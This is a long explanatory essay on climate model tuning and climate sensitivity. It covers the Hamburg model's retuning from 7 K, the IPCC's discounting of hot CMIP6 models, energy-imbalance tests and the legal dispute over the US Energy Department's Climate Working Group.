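Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model loses an extra 6 watts per square metre when the sea is 4 K warmer, so its λ is 1.5. If the corrected model loses only an extra 3 watts per square metre, its λ is 0.75, half as large. The formula then gives an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 3.5 × 1.5 / 0.75 = 7 K. The team ended up at 2.8 K, which requires a λ 25% larger than the old model's.

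The formula assumes that carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat in both versions, and that a change in λ in the short test carries over to the full model. The short test leaves out some effects, such as melting sea ice and the extra warming near the poles. But the team checked the shortcut against the full experiment at least once during development. The shortcut gave nearly 5 K for one version, and the full experiment gave 4.8 K.

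### The cloud settings

The most effective setting controls how strongly air rising in small, shallow clouds mixes with the air around it. In the corrected model this mixing was weak, so rising air stayed moist, climbed high and rained out much of its water, which left the layer between about 1 and 3 km dry. Nearly all the low cloud sat in the bottom kilometre. In a warmer climate, this kind of convection carries more moisture out of the bottom kilometre, so the clouds there shrank and the surface absorbed more sunlight.

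In its first tests, the team increased the mixing tenfold. The rising air then left more of its moisture between 1 and 3 km, and clouds formed there too. When the model warmed, it still lost cloud near the surface but gained some higher up, and the two changes roughly cancelled. Mauritsen and Roeckner report that the adjustment did not make other parts of the simulation worse. The team also drew on studies, not yet published, of how mixing affects low clouds, which gave the adjustment some independent support.

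The mixing alone was not enough. While the team was preparing the full model, the estimated sensitivity gradually rose back to nearly 5 K. The scientists identified the parameters responsible and lowered the sensitivity again, but this left the model with Arctic sea ice that was too thin and too little rain over tropical land. Two of the settings that lowered sensitivity were causing these problems.

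One setting determines how humid the air must be before clouds form. Reducing this threshold at higher altitudes lowered the model's sensitivity but dried out tropical land, and Mauritsen and Roeckner say they do not understand how the effect on rain works. The other setting affects how much ice cold clouds contain. As the world warms, some of that ice becomes liquid, which reflects more sunlight, so clouds that start with more ice slow the warming more. But icier clouds reflect less sunlight to begin with, so more summer sun reaches the Arctic and the sea ice thins.

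The team reached a compromise after discovering that it could also reduce sensitivity by forming more of the low, flat cloud that lies beneath a layer of warmer air. The final model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 K. Throughout, the team judged the cloud feedbacks by their combined effect and set no limits on each one, so Mauritsen and Roeckner warn that individual feedbacks may differ from independent estimates. Several errors could cancel and still produce the right total.

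CM3, an American climate model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols cooled it strongly. After finalizing the model, its developers found that they could get more realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size. Hourdin and colleagues point out that the required size was smaller than observations support. The change would have improved the warming by making the cloud physics less accurate, a flaw that the German team's stronger mixing does not seem to have had.

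### How well past warming rules out 7 K

A high-sensitivity model can match past warming if something else holds the warming back. To find out whether the 7 K version could have been rescued in this way, Mauritsen and Roeckner built a very simple model with two layers, one for the atmosphere and upper ocean and one for the deep ocean. Extra heat warms the upper layer, which loses some heat to space and passes some down to the deep layer. For warming over a century or so, this is roughly

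warming ≈ F / (λ + k)

where F is the total extra heating and k describes how strongly the deep ocean holds back surface warming. In the simple model k is about 0.96 watts per square metre per degree. Reducing λ from 1.65 to 0.85 raises long-run sensitivity to 7 K, partly because λ shrinks further as this model warms. But λ + k only falls from 2.61 to 1.81, so the approximate warming so far rises by about 44%. Past temperatures are therefore a weaker test of sensitivity than one might expect, since the deep ocean delays much of the difference between models.

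The researchers ran the simple model from 1850 to 2011 and compared it with observations.

| Version | Aerosol cooling (watts per square metre) | Match with past temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned sensitivity | 0.65 | Close throughout |
| 7 K | 0.65 | About 0.5 K too warm |
| 7 K with strong aerosol cooling | about 1.5 | Total about right, but too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s |

The last version fails because aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while heating from greenhouse gases kept rising. A model with strong aerosol cooling and high sensitivity is therefore too cold in the middle of the record and then warms too fast at the end.

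This is reasonable evidence against 7 K, with some limits. Mauritsen and Roeckner took the simple model's parameters from the tuned model, so the test is not fully independent of the tuning. The rate at which the planet was gaining heat in 2011 also doesn't distinguish the versions, because it was similar in both, at 0.76 watts per square metre in the standard version and 0.80 in the one with strong aerosols. Mauritsen and Roeckner also describe one way the sensitivity could still be high. If the oceans have so far warmed in a pattern that helps the planet lose heat, past warming could be modest even though long-run warming would be large.

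Moving the model away from 7 K fits the definition of a correction, because thermometer records gave the team good reason to think the output was wrong. Choosing 3 K is harder to justify. In *Tuning in to climate models* (2016), NASA climate modeller Gavin Schmidt considered it probably justified to avoid 7 K, since plenty of evidence rules out such a high value, but not to tune to a specific value within the accepted range of 2 to 4.5 K.

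Mauritsen and Roeckner write that they lowered sensitivity only as a means of better matching past warming. This answers part of the criticism, but in practice the team used a sensitivity of 3 K as its guide from one overnight test to the next, and the authors estimate that anything from 2 to 4 K would have been at least marginally satisfactory. Choosing 3 K within that range was closer to an educated guess than to a correction. The model's resulting 2.8 K partly reflects the team's expectations, so it is not fully independent evidence that the Earth's sensitivity is near 3 K.

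### The missing hot models

Mauritsen and Roeckner do not think their 7 K result was a fluke. Sensitivity is the trapped heat divided by λ, so underestimating λ changes sensitivity more than overestimating it by the same amount. With 4 watts of trapped heat and a λ of 1.2, sensitivity is 3.3 K. If λ is 0.4 too high, sensitivity falls to 2.5 K, but if λ is 0.4 too low, it rises to 5 K. Modellers who make many small, unrelated choices should therefore occasionally produce a very sensitive model.

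The two researchers compared the spread expected from this reasoning with the models in the third and fifth phases of CMIP and found fewer high-sensitivity models than expected. There may have been too few models for a smooth distribution, or the reasoning may not apply to very high values. They also admit that other centres may have discarded such models before anyone outside saw them. They write that their own experience supports this explanation, but they cannot say how common the practice is.

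If centres did discard their hottest models and publish the rest, the published models would agree with one another more than the evidence warrants. This could happen without any centre acting in bad faith. Each might find a plausible fault in a model that warmed too much and never look for one in a model that warmed by the expected amount. Hourdin and colleagues warn that if modellers converge on the same targets, the spread of results will shrink artificially, which would not reduce the uncertainty "but only hide it".

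The sixth phase did include some very sensitive models, which the UN climate panel later discounted. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite evidence that their high sensitivity came from a general change in how modellers represent clouds outside the tropics, so the presence of these models does not show that centres have stopped discarding outliers.

### Using the same data to tune and to confirm

The tuned model follows the observed warming very well. The real temperature only occasionally falls outside the range of 100 simulations. Philosophers of science disagree about how much credit a model deserves for matching data it was tuned to match.

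John Worrall defends a strict rule, known as use-novelty, that evidence supports a theory only if nobody used that evidence to construct the theory. If scientists use data to set an adjustable number in a theory, they learn which version of the theory to adopt, assuming the theory is right. On Worrall's view, the data give them no further reason to believe the theory itself.

Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl reject the rule in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013). They argue that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, whether or not modellers also used it for tuning. In an invented example, models A and B each have ten possible settings, all equally plausible at the start. One of A's settings and five of B's reproduce past warming. Modellers can tune both models to fit perfectly, but the observed warming was five times as probable under B (5 in 10)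 as under A (1 in 10). Someone who began undecided should now favour B by five to one. The same data thus help both to tune the models and to choose between them.

In *Predictivism and Old Evidence* (2015), Mathias Frisch takes a position between these. He argues for a weak form of predictivism, the view that a successful prediction can confirm a model more strongly than a match achieved by adjustment, and counts climate model tuning among the cases where this holds. The example of A and B helps show why this might matter in practice. No one can run a real climate model with every plausible combination of settings and count how many fit. If modellers report only the version that worked, readers cannot tell whether the model resembles A or B.

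Worrall's rule implies that the German model's match with total past warming gives no support to its basic design. Under Steele and Werndl's approach, the warming record favours the 2.8 K version over the 7 K version of the same model, but the team cannot use the record to make that choice and then count it again as separate confirmation. The match also gives little support to the design, because the same design could produce either sensitivity.

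The path of the warming over the decades is somewhat better evidence than the total, because the team tuned the model using overnight estimates of sensitivity and did not adjust it year by year to the temperature record. The version with strong aerosols shows that a model can get the total right and still get the path wrong. But the scientists already knew the path, so matching it was not a true prediction either.

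Mauritsen and Roeckner call a match with past warming "a necessary, but insufficient test" of projections. Temperatures recorded after the 2014 tuning are better evidence because they weren't used in it, though a decade or so contains a lot of natural variation. Hourdin and colleagues suggest a stronger test. Modellers could build versions with very high and very low sensitivity that all match recent warming, then run them for the last ice age or for the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago. Versions that failed to reproduce those climates could be ruled out using evidence that wasn't used to build them.

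### Disclosure and the fear of critics

Few centres had been this open about their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues note that CMIP's fifth phase did not require modellers to document it. They suggest that many modellers saw tuning as unscientific tinkering, and that some feared that explaining it would help people who question climate projections. Bjorn Stevens, a director of the Hamburg institute, told *Science* that the community "became defensive" and was afraid to discuss things that opponents might use unfairly.

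Curry, a climatologist who has long criticised how the field handles uncertainty, called this behaviour "pathetic". Curry thought the secrecy kept modellers from developing good tuning practices, and meant that the people who wrote climate assessments and the policymakers who relied on them didn't know how uncertain the models were. Curry had also argued that scientists who tune models to twentieth-century warming cannot then use the match to show what caused the warming, and quotes an email in which Gabi Hegerl, who studies the causes of climate change, raised the same concern.

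This last objection is sound for the total amount of warming. It is weaker for studies that identify causes by comparing patterns, such as where and when the warming occurred, and estimate the size of each influence from observations. Tuning the global total affects those studies less, although it might still affect the patterns.

In Climate Etc.'s *The art and science of climate model tuning* (2016), Curry also asked how every model could reproduce past warming accurately when their sensitivities differ by a factor of two. Part of the answer may be the trade-off with aerosols. A 2007 study found that the more sensitive models of the time tended to have weaker total heating, though the pattern was less clear in later models. But the models also agree less closely than the question implies. Schmidt points out that simulated warming from 1900 to 1999 ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C in the fifth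 phase of CMIP, far too wide a spread for every centre to have tuned precisely to the record.

Schmidt rejected the idea of a general taboo as "demonstrably untrue", since scientists had discussed tuning in papers and on Schmidt's own site, RealClimate. In a comment below the post, Julia Hargreaves counted 22 papers in the journal *Geoscientific Model Development* that mentioned tuning in their abstracts, only six of them from before 2015. Modellers therefore seem to have discussed the subject openly but not often. Schmidt agreed that they needed to be clearer about what they do.

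The Hamburg case also gives little support to the suspicion that modellers tune their models to exaggerate warming, since the team tuned its model to warm less. If other centres did quietly discard models, Mauritsen and Roeckner's evidence suggests that those models warmed too much, and readers who saw only the surviving models would have had too little warning of extreme outcomes.

The survey by Hourdin and colleagues shows why modellers would struggle to agree on a general rule about tuning. Of the 23 centres surveyed, eight rated twentieth-century warming as a very important or decisive target in development, and seven did not consider it at all. Some modellers think it wasteful to ignore a useful observation, while others want to keep it for testing. The centres had sent people to a workshop on tuning, so they may be more comfortable with the practice than most.

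Either approach is defensible, but users need to know which one a centre took. If two models match past warming equally well but only one was tuned to do so, the match is stronger evidence for the other. An analyst who gives models more weight for matching the record, without knowing how they were tuned, may be favouring models that were tuned to match it.

Hourdin and colleagues therefore recommended that each centre publish a document on its tuning alongside its data, disclosing whether the team had used the twentieth-century trend and any parameters it had pushed to their limits. Mauritsen and Roeckner did much of this for their own model. They also published notes on the settings and estimated feedback in each trial, so outsiders can trace how the sensitivity rose from 3.5 K to 7 K and then fell.

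### What CMIP7 requires

The project's current phase, CMIP7, requires some model documentation, but none about tuning. Hassell and Levavasseur (2024), in *Essential Model Documentation (EMD) for CMIP7*, drafted a form that centres must complete before they can publish their data. It has entries for a model's components, their grids, the calendar and published references, but none for tuning. The list of record types in CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD* does not include tuning either. *Essential Model Documentation (EMD)* (2025), a summary of the finished version, says the form should avoid "burdensome requirements" and more detail belongs in the papers it cites. The system was ready to accept data by June 2026, according to CMIP (2026).

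Centres are more likely to complete a short form, and users can compare its entries easily, but tuning can matter more than much of what the form records. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, write that models must be tuned before the main experiments begin, and that small changes in tuning can give very different results. They also mention two models from the previous phase, CESM2 and NorESM2, which have very similar atmospheric components. CESM2 had a sensitivity of 5.2 K and one version of NorESM2 had 2.5 K. A user who read only about their components could expect them to behave alike.

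How much outsiders learn about tuning thus depends on what each centre chooses to publish. The Hamburg institute has replaced its old model with ICON XPP, which it plans to use for CMIP7. Müller, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *The ICON-based Earth System Model for climate predictions and projections*, state that they tuned it mainly to pre-industrial conditions, including the energy balance, average temperature, Atlantic circulation and sea ice. They also list each parameter they changed next to its default value.

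Past warming is not among those targets, yet the new model warms by about 1.2°C from the 1850s, similar to observations. That match is better evidence than the old model's, as long as the warming record did not influence the team's choices in other ways. One of the paper's referees asked for more information on how the team reached each value, and noted that Müller and colleagues would tune the model further before CMIP7. If they use past warming as a target in that final round, the match will be a much weaker test.

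Some groups are making tuning more systematic. Tuning by hand is slow and relies heavily on expert knowledge, so Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*, use fast statistical imitations of a climate model to search for good settings. Someone still has to choose which observations the model should match, but Hourdin and colleagues note that modellers using an automatic method must write such judgements down as numbers, so others can inspect them and repeat the procedure.

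Modelers could also publish several tunings of the same model, as Hourdin and colleagues and Schmidt have both recommended. NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies is preparing such a set for CMIP7, according to a conference abstract that Schmidt co-authored in EGU's *Constraining climate* (2026). Users could then see how much the model's sensitivity depends on settings that the observations don't determine. The set will contain only versions that the team considers consistent with observations, so users will also need to know which observations it chose and whether they included past warming.

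## How the UN climate panel discounted its hottest models

The Hamburg institute's scientists could retune their model when it warmed too much. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) runs no models and instead assesses what research centres publish. For its August 2021 report, those centres had supplied about 50 models from the sixth phase of CMIP, many of which warmed more than any model in the previous phase. The panel could not change these models, but it could decide how much weight to give each one.

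### Fifty models and a narrower range

In *#NotAllModels* (2021), NASA's Gavin Schmidt counted eight models with an equilibrium climate sensitivity above 5 K. Most came from highly respected groups, including Britain's Hadley Centre, and simulated today's climate very well, so the panel could not dismiss them as poor work. *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a Carbon Brief guest article by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues explaining a comment they had published in *Nature*, reports that 18% of the new models exceeded 5 K and 27% were more sensitive than any model of the previous phase.

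Other evidence supported a narrower range. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues published a review that put sensitivity between 2.6 and 4.1 K with a probability of 66%, and between 2.2 and 4.9 K with a probability of 90%. The review implied about a one in twenty chance that sensitivity was more than 5 K, while weighting the models equally would have put that chance at nearly one in five.

Sherwood and colleagues used three lines of evidence. The first was the physics of individual feedbacks, such as how low clouds respond to warming, which scientists study with satellites, theory and detailed simulations of small areas. The second was the warming since the nineteenth century, compared with the heating that caused it. The third was the climate of the distant past, especially the last ice age and the warm Pliocene. Researchers use chemical traces in old sediments to estimate how much the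 temperature differed then, and compare that with the differences in carbon dioxide and ice cover.

The review combined these lines of evidence with Bayes' rule. For each possible sensitivity, the researchers estimated how probable each line of evidence would be if that value were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The invented figures below show the effect for someone who starts with only three possible values, all equally likely.

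| Sensitivity | Physics alone | Recent warming alone | Ancient climates alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 K | 15% | 35% | 20% | 7% |
| 3 K | 55% | 40% | 55% | 81% |
| 5 K | 30% | 25% | 25% | 12% |

Each line of evidence alone gives 5 K a chance of at least a quarter, but together they cut it to about an eighth. Multiplying the three is valid only if their errors are unrelated. If one mistaken assumption affected two of them, the combined range would be too narrow. Sherwood and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation under different assumptions, which moved the range but did not make very high values likely.

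The panel reached similar figures, with a best estimate of 3 K, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K and a very likely range of 2 to 5 K. Its previous report had given a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 K. The agreement with Sherwood's review is weaker confirmation than it appears, because at least three scientists worked on both the review and the panel's chapter on sensitivity. One of them, Thorsten Mauritsen, had helped tune the Hamburg model.

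### From equal votes to assessed warming

In earlier reports the panel had mostly averaged the models. Climate scientists call this practice "model democracy", and they knew it was hard to justify. Centres share code and assumptions, so 50 models do not give 50 independent estimates, and nobody designed the collection to cover the possibilities evenly. Schmidt says the practice lasted because it did little harm. Sensitivities in CMIP's fifth phase ran from 2.1 to 4.6 K, which happened to match the range that experts already considered reasonable.

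This resembles one-sided checking, because equal voting had the same flaws in 2013 as in 2021, but the panel replaced it only after it produced an unexpected answer. In the panel's defence, researchers had criticised equal voting for years, and Hausfather and colleagues say that no one had found a better method that worked generally.

The replacement had three steps. First, the panel took three published studies that had weighted the models by how well they reproduced past warming. A common way to do this is to plot each model's past warming against its future warming and draw a line through the points. Suppose models that warmed by 0.2°C per decade in recent decades project 2.5°C of further warming, and models that warmed by 0.3°C per decade project 4°C. If the observed warming is 0.22°C per decade, the line gives a projection of 2.8°C. Models far from the observed value still affect the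 slope of the line, but they no longer raise the estimate as they would raise a simple average.

Second, the panel ran an emulator, a simple model that calculates only global quantities, much like the two-layer model that Mauritsen and Roeckner used to test the 7 K result. Users can set an emulator's sensitivity, and the panel set it to match its own assessment. Third, the panel combined the emulator's projections with the average of the three weighted projections, separately for each emissions scenario.

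The resulting "assessed warming" for 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the models, depending on the scenario. Measured from 2015–2020, that is 15% to 29% less warming.

The temperature record influenced both halves of this calculation, because it determined the weights in the three studies and was one of the lines of evidence behind the emulator's sensitivity. The agreement between the halves is therefore not independent support for either, though averaging them does not create the false precision that multiplying them would. The weighting can also favour models tuned to match the record. Schmidt notes that the developers of CESM2, one of the hot models, had used the historical trend as a target.

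Even so, there are good reasons to call the change a correction. Studies had found that very sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and that the ones tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it. The panel also discounted models with very low sensitivity, though only about two had a sensitivity below 2 K. And it printed the raw projections next to the assessed ones, so readers could see the size of the adjustment.

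### What the panel kept, and what it left to others

The panel still used the hot models in maps of what the world would look like at fixed levels of warming, such as 1.5, 2 and 4°C. A hot model might reach 2°C in 2035 and a cooler one in 2055, but a researcher can compare the two models' rainfall in the years around each one's date. It then matters much less that the hot model warms too fast, and researchers can still use its information about rain, wind and soil.

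Cedric Knight, a reader of Schmidt's article, asked in a comment why anyone should trust rainfall maps from models whose temperatures the panel had discounted. Using fixed warming levels partly answers this, because a model can overestimate how fast the world warms and still place the rain correctly in a world that is 2°C warmer. But Hausfather and colleagues concede that the speed of warming and the location of aerosol pollution may alter some results. Policymakers also need to know when the world will reach each level, which the maps do not show.

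Hot models are also useful for planning for unlikely disasters. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of a sensitivity above 5 K at more than 5%. An engineer designing a dam or a flood barrier may care more about that possibility than the best estimate, and the hot models are the only full simulations of such a world. Hausfather and colleagues objected to the number of hot models, because it shifted the average and the range upwards.

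The panel published assessed projections only for the global average temperature and sea level, so someone studying heatwaves in Spain or wheat yields in India still had to use the separate models. Many of these researchers simply averaged them. Hausfather and colleagues warned that such studies would exaggerate extreme heat, the loss of Arctic sea ice, water scarcity and the spread of infectious disease. A reader who compared these studies with older ones might also think that scientists had discovered worse effects, when part of the difference came from the hotter models.

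They asked researchers to stop using the plain average of the models and to work with fixed warming levels where they could. Where dates mattered, they recommended leaving out models with a transient climate response outside the panel's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 K. The transient response is how much a model has warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles, if the gas increases by 1% a year. Doubling takes about 70 years at that rate, and the deep ocean is still warming at that point, so the figure is lower than the equilibrium sensitivity. The screen removed 40% of the models, and the rest closely reproduced the panel's global projections. A screen based on equilibrium sensitivity would have removed 60%.

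A simple cut-off is easy to apply and for others to check, but it is crude. Hausfather and colleagues cite drought in the south-western United States, where the models disagree widely for reasons that have little to do with sensitivity. Excluding models there would discard information without making the projections more reliable.

### Hansen's case for a higher sensitivity

James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies for three decades, thinks the panel made the opposite mistake and underestimated the danger. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) put sensitivity at 4.5 K, give or take 1 K, and say the evidence rules out the panel's best estimate of 3 K with more than 99% confidence. They blame the panel's reliance on climate models.

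Their first argument comes from the last ice age. Changes in greenhouse gases and surface reflectivity reduced the planet's heating by about 6 watts per square metre, and doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4. A project that inferred ocean temperatures from the remains of tiny sea creatures found that the ice age was 3.6°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, which gives a sensitivity of 3.6 × 4/6 = 2.4°C. But the method assumed that each species had always preferred the same temperatures. Newer chemical measurements suggest about 7°C of cooling at the coldest point, and the same calculation then gives 4.7°C. Hansen and Kharecha's full estimate is 4.8°C, with a 95% range of 3.6 to 6°C.

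The second argument concerns clouds. Satellites show that the share of sunlight the Earth reflects has fallen by about half a percentage point in 25 years, so the planet absorbs an extra 1.7 watts per square metre. Hansen and Kharecha attribute between 1 and 1.5 watts of the increase to clouds responding to warming. They express the effect of feedbacks as

sensitivity = 1.2 K / (1 − g)

where 1.2 K is the warming from doubled carbon dioxide alone and *g* is the combined strength of the feedbacks. Water vapour and melting ice give a *g* of about 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2.4 K. If clouds add 0.1, the result is 3 K, and if they add 0.25, it is 4.8 K. A modest error about clouds therefore makes a large difference.

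The third argument concerns the match with past warming, which is central to the panel's method. Nobody has measured how strongly aerosols have cooled the planet. If their cooling effect stayed constant from 1970 to 2005, as the panel estimated, a sensitivity of about 3 K fits the temperature record. If it grew by 0.5 watts per square metre, the sensitivity must be about 4.5 K to fit the record. The panel could therefore mark down a sensitive model for warming too much in the past when the error lies in the model's aerosols.

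This last point is a sound warning, and Mauritsen and Roeckner's experiment with strong aerosols showed a similar trade-off. But the warning does not establish that aerosol cooling grew. Hansen and Kharecha support that claim partly with aerosol simulations, although they criticise the panel for depending on simulations. Their estimate that cleaner ship fuel may have added as much as 0.5 watts of heating is about five times another group's figure.

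Jessica Tierney and colleagues, who produced one of the main sets of chemical measurements that Hansen and Kharecha use, estimated a sensitivity of 3.4 K from their own ice-age data in 2020. Their 95% range, 2.4 to 4.5 K, includes the panel's best estimate. The result depends heavily on how much heating the planet lost. If 7°C of cooling came from a loss of 8 watts instead of 6, the sensitivity would be 3.5 K. The claim of 99% confidence assumes that Hansen and Kharecha's margin of error covers all such disagreements, which it probably does not.

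Hansen's estimate of climate sensitivity, 4.5 K, lies within the panel's very likely range, so he and the panel disagree over whether that value is improbable or the best estimate. Nothing suggests that the panel gave the hot models less weight because their results were frightening. But its critics identified evidence that could test its judgement, above all the satellite record of the planet's energy balance.

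### Tests from the Earth's energy imbalance

The Earth currently absorbs more energy from the sun than it sends back to space, and most of the surplus warms the oceans. NASA instruments known as CERES have tracked this energy imbalance since the start of the century. In the terms used for the Hamburg model,

imbalance = F − λ × warming

where F is again the total extra heating and λ the extra heat lost per degree. Suppose F is 2.7 watts per square metre. A model that has warmed by 1.3 K and loses 1.3 watts per degree sheds 1.7 watts and still gains 1. A more sensitive model that has warmed by 1.7 K but loses only 0.8 watts per degree sheds 1.4 and gains 1.3. Other things being equal, a larger imbalance today suggests a higher sensitivity.

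The imbalance has grown faster than most models simulate. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) compared the trend from 2001 to 2023 with models from CMIP's sixth phase. The total trend was of little use for telling the models apart, because models with very different sensitivities gave similar totals. Separating absorbed sunlight from the heat that the planet radiates was more informative. In an invented example, absorbed sunlight in one model increases by 0.3 watts per decade while outgoing heat stays the same. In another model, absorbed sunlight increases by 0.8 and outgoing heat by 0.5. The total is 0.3 in both, although sunlight and outgoing heat each change much more in the second model.

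The satellites show large changes in both parts. Every model with a sensitivity below 2.5 K simulated small changes, and models at or below 2.93 K fell outside the observed range. Myhre and colleagues considered whether a faster decline in aerosols could reconcile a sensitivity of 2.5 K with the observations. They calculated that scientists would have to be underestimating the heating from that decline by at least 50%. Their result does not set an upper limit on sensitivity, because models above 4 K varied widely.

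*Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compared 239 runs of 30 models with the average observed imbalance from 2001 to 2025, rather than with its trend. Many models gain or lose energy through faults in their code, so the researchers first subtracted each model's imbalance in a simulation without human influence. Thirteen models then matched the observed average, 15 were too low and two were too high. Among the 28 models with a known climate sensitivity, the more sensitive ones generally had a larger imbalance, and those with sensitivities between 3 and 5 K best matched the observations.

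The two studies differ mainly because they measure different things. A model can get the average right and the trend wrong. For example, if the real imbalance rose from 0.4 to 1.2 watts and the simulated one rose from 0.7 to 0.9, both would average 0.8. Bimpiri and colleagues acknowledge a similar pattern in the models, which were too high at first and too low later. They take this as a sign that natural variation, or a mistake in the heating given to the models, caused the weak trends. If the models were simply not sensitive enough, one would expect their imbalance to be too low from the start.

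Their use of many runs also explains why their result differs from that of Myhre and colleagues, who compared the record imbalance of 2023 with one run of each model and reported that it was higher than in any of them. Some of the 239 runs reached that level by chance. A single run includes one random sequence of weather and ocean currents, so it can make a model look worse than it is.

Both studies count against models with sensitivities below about 3 K. The upper limit of 5 K comes only from Bimpiri and colleagues, and both ends of their range depend on the assumed heating. If aerosol cooling has weakened faster than it does in the models, part of the observed imbalance is unrelated to sensitivity, and the true range could be lower.

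*Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested the temperature record that the panel had relied on. One of the main weighting studies used the trend from 1981 to 2014, which ends with a period of slow warming. The researchers trained a statistical model to recognise natural variation from the pattern of surface temperatures, then removed the effect of that variation. They concluded that estimates of the transient response based on trends ending in 2014 were about 0.3 K too low, partly because of natural variation and partly because they lacked data from the following decade.

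Their revised range is 1.9 to 2.6 K, which overlaps only a little with the screen of 1.4 to 2.2 K that Hausfather and colleagues recommended in 2022. They write that it is becoming harder to exclude the high-sensitivity models entirely. A researcher who follows the 2022 advice keeps models at 1.5 K, which now look doubtful, and drops models at 2.4 K, which look plausible. The new range is far from settled, however. Even after filtering, only one family of models matched both the temperature and energy trends, so the models may share a fault that distorts the estimate.

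Schmidt (2026), in *Koonin’s Continuing Calumnies*, compared the models with temperatures up to 2025. Several with sensitivities up to about 5 K were consistent with the observations, but the five most sensitive were not. The panel's decision to discount those five has therefore held up against evidence it did not have. Its best estimate of sensitivity, 3 K, looks less secure, because it lies at the bottom of the range that Bimpiri and colleagues favour.

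### Who chooses the experts

The panel's figures were expert judgements, so they depended on who the experts were. Governments and observer organisations nominate the panel's authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects them. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors. Any qualified person could comment on the drafts, and the authors had to answer more than 78,000 comments, which the panel published with the replies. This process let dissenters object before publication and lets outsiders see how the authors responded, though it does not prevent shared mistakes, particularly when the same specialists write the main reviews and the assessment.

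The US Energy Department did almost the reverse in 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had run a fracking services company, personally phoned scientists and invited them to write a climate report. *How Chris Wright recruited a team to upend climate science* (Storrow, 2025) names the five members of the Climate Working Group as the climatologists Judith Curry, John Christy and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. All five were known for questioning mainstream findings about the dangers of warming. In 2017 the Heartland Institute, a conservative organisation, had put four of them on a list of sceptics for a proposed government debate.

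In his foreword, Wright calls them "a diverse team of independent experts" and says he had no control over their conclusions. The department released the 141-page report on 29 July 2025, the day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its endangerment finding. This 2009 finding, that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, is the legal basis for regulating them. Curry said that the authors had finished in May and that the department delayed publication to coincide with the proposal.

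Emails released in a later court case show how closely the two were connected. One official told the group that its "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding (Environmental Defense Fund, *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*, 2026). In April, Spencer wrote to the others that he hoped to provide enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the original decision into question. Waldman's *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (2026) reports that eight of the department's own reviewers criticised a draft. One called its treatment of climate models an "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement". An adviser who coordinated the work predicted that the group would reject most of the comments.

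More than 85 scientists answered the report on 2 September. In the summary of their review, *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, Dessler and Kopp say that the evidence of danger has grown stronger since 2009 and that the report fails to represent this. Hausfather, who led a 2019 paper on older climate models, complained that the working group had taken one graph from the supplement and left out the paper's main conclusion, that the models had mostly performed well. Curry replied that the group had wanted to make a different point and found the graph informative. Authors may use a graph for their own purposes, but readers judging climate models need to know what the same study found overall.

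Those scientists had organised themselves, so they were not a neutral sample either. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, convened a separate committee of sixteen. In September the committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that stronger evidence now supported it. The Academies usually write reports at the government's request, but they started and paid for this one themselves.

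The hot models also came up in the dispute. At a public debate in February 2026, Koonin said that some models in CMIP's sixth phase are too sensitive. Schmidt agrees, and co-wrote the *Nature* comment that said so, but he objects that Koonin then spoke of "the models" in general. The panel had already discounted the hottest models in its projections, so those models' faults are a poor argument against the projections.

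The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two campaign groups, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires groups that advise the government to have balanced membership, meet openly and make their records public. Wright dissolved the working group in a letter of 3 September, and Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025) reports that government lawyers then cited the dissolution in their defence. The lawyers later stopped contesting the transparency claim, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*.

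On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young declared that the law applied to the group and that the department had broken it. SEJ's *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules* quotes a news report that the group had met at least 18 times in secret. Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* shows that Young considered the release of the records a sufficient remedy and dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence that it had broken the law. The judgment concerned how the department set up and ran the group, not whether the group's scientific claims were right.

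The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February. The group's report had helped launch the proposal, but the EPA stated in the final rule that it "is not relying on" the report, partly because of concerns that commenters had raised, as NationofChange's *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal* (2026) notes.

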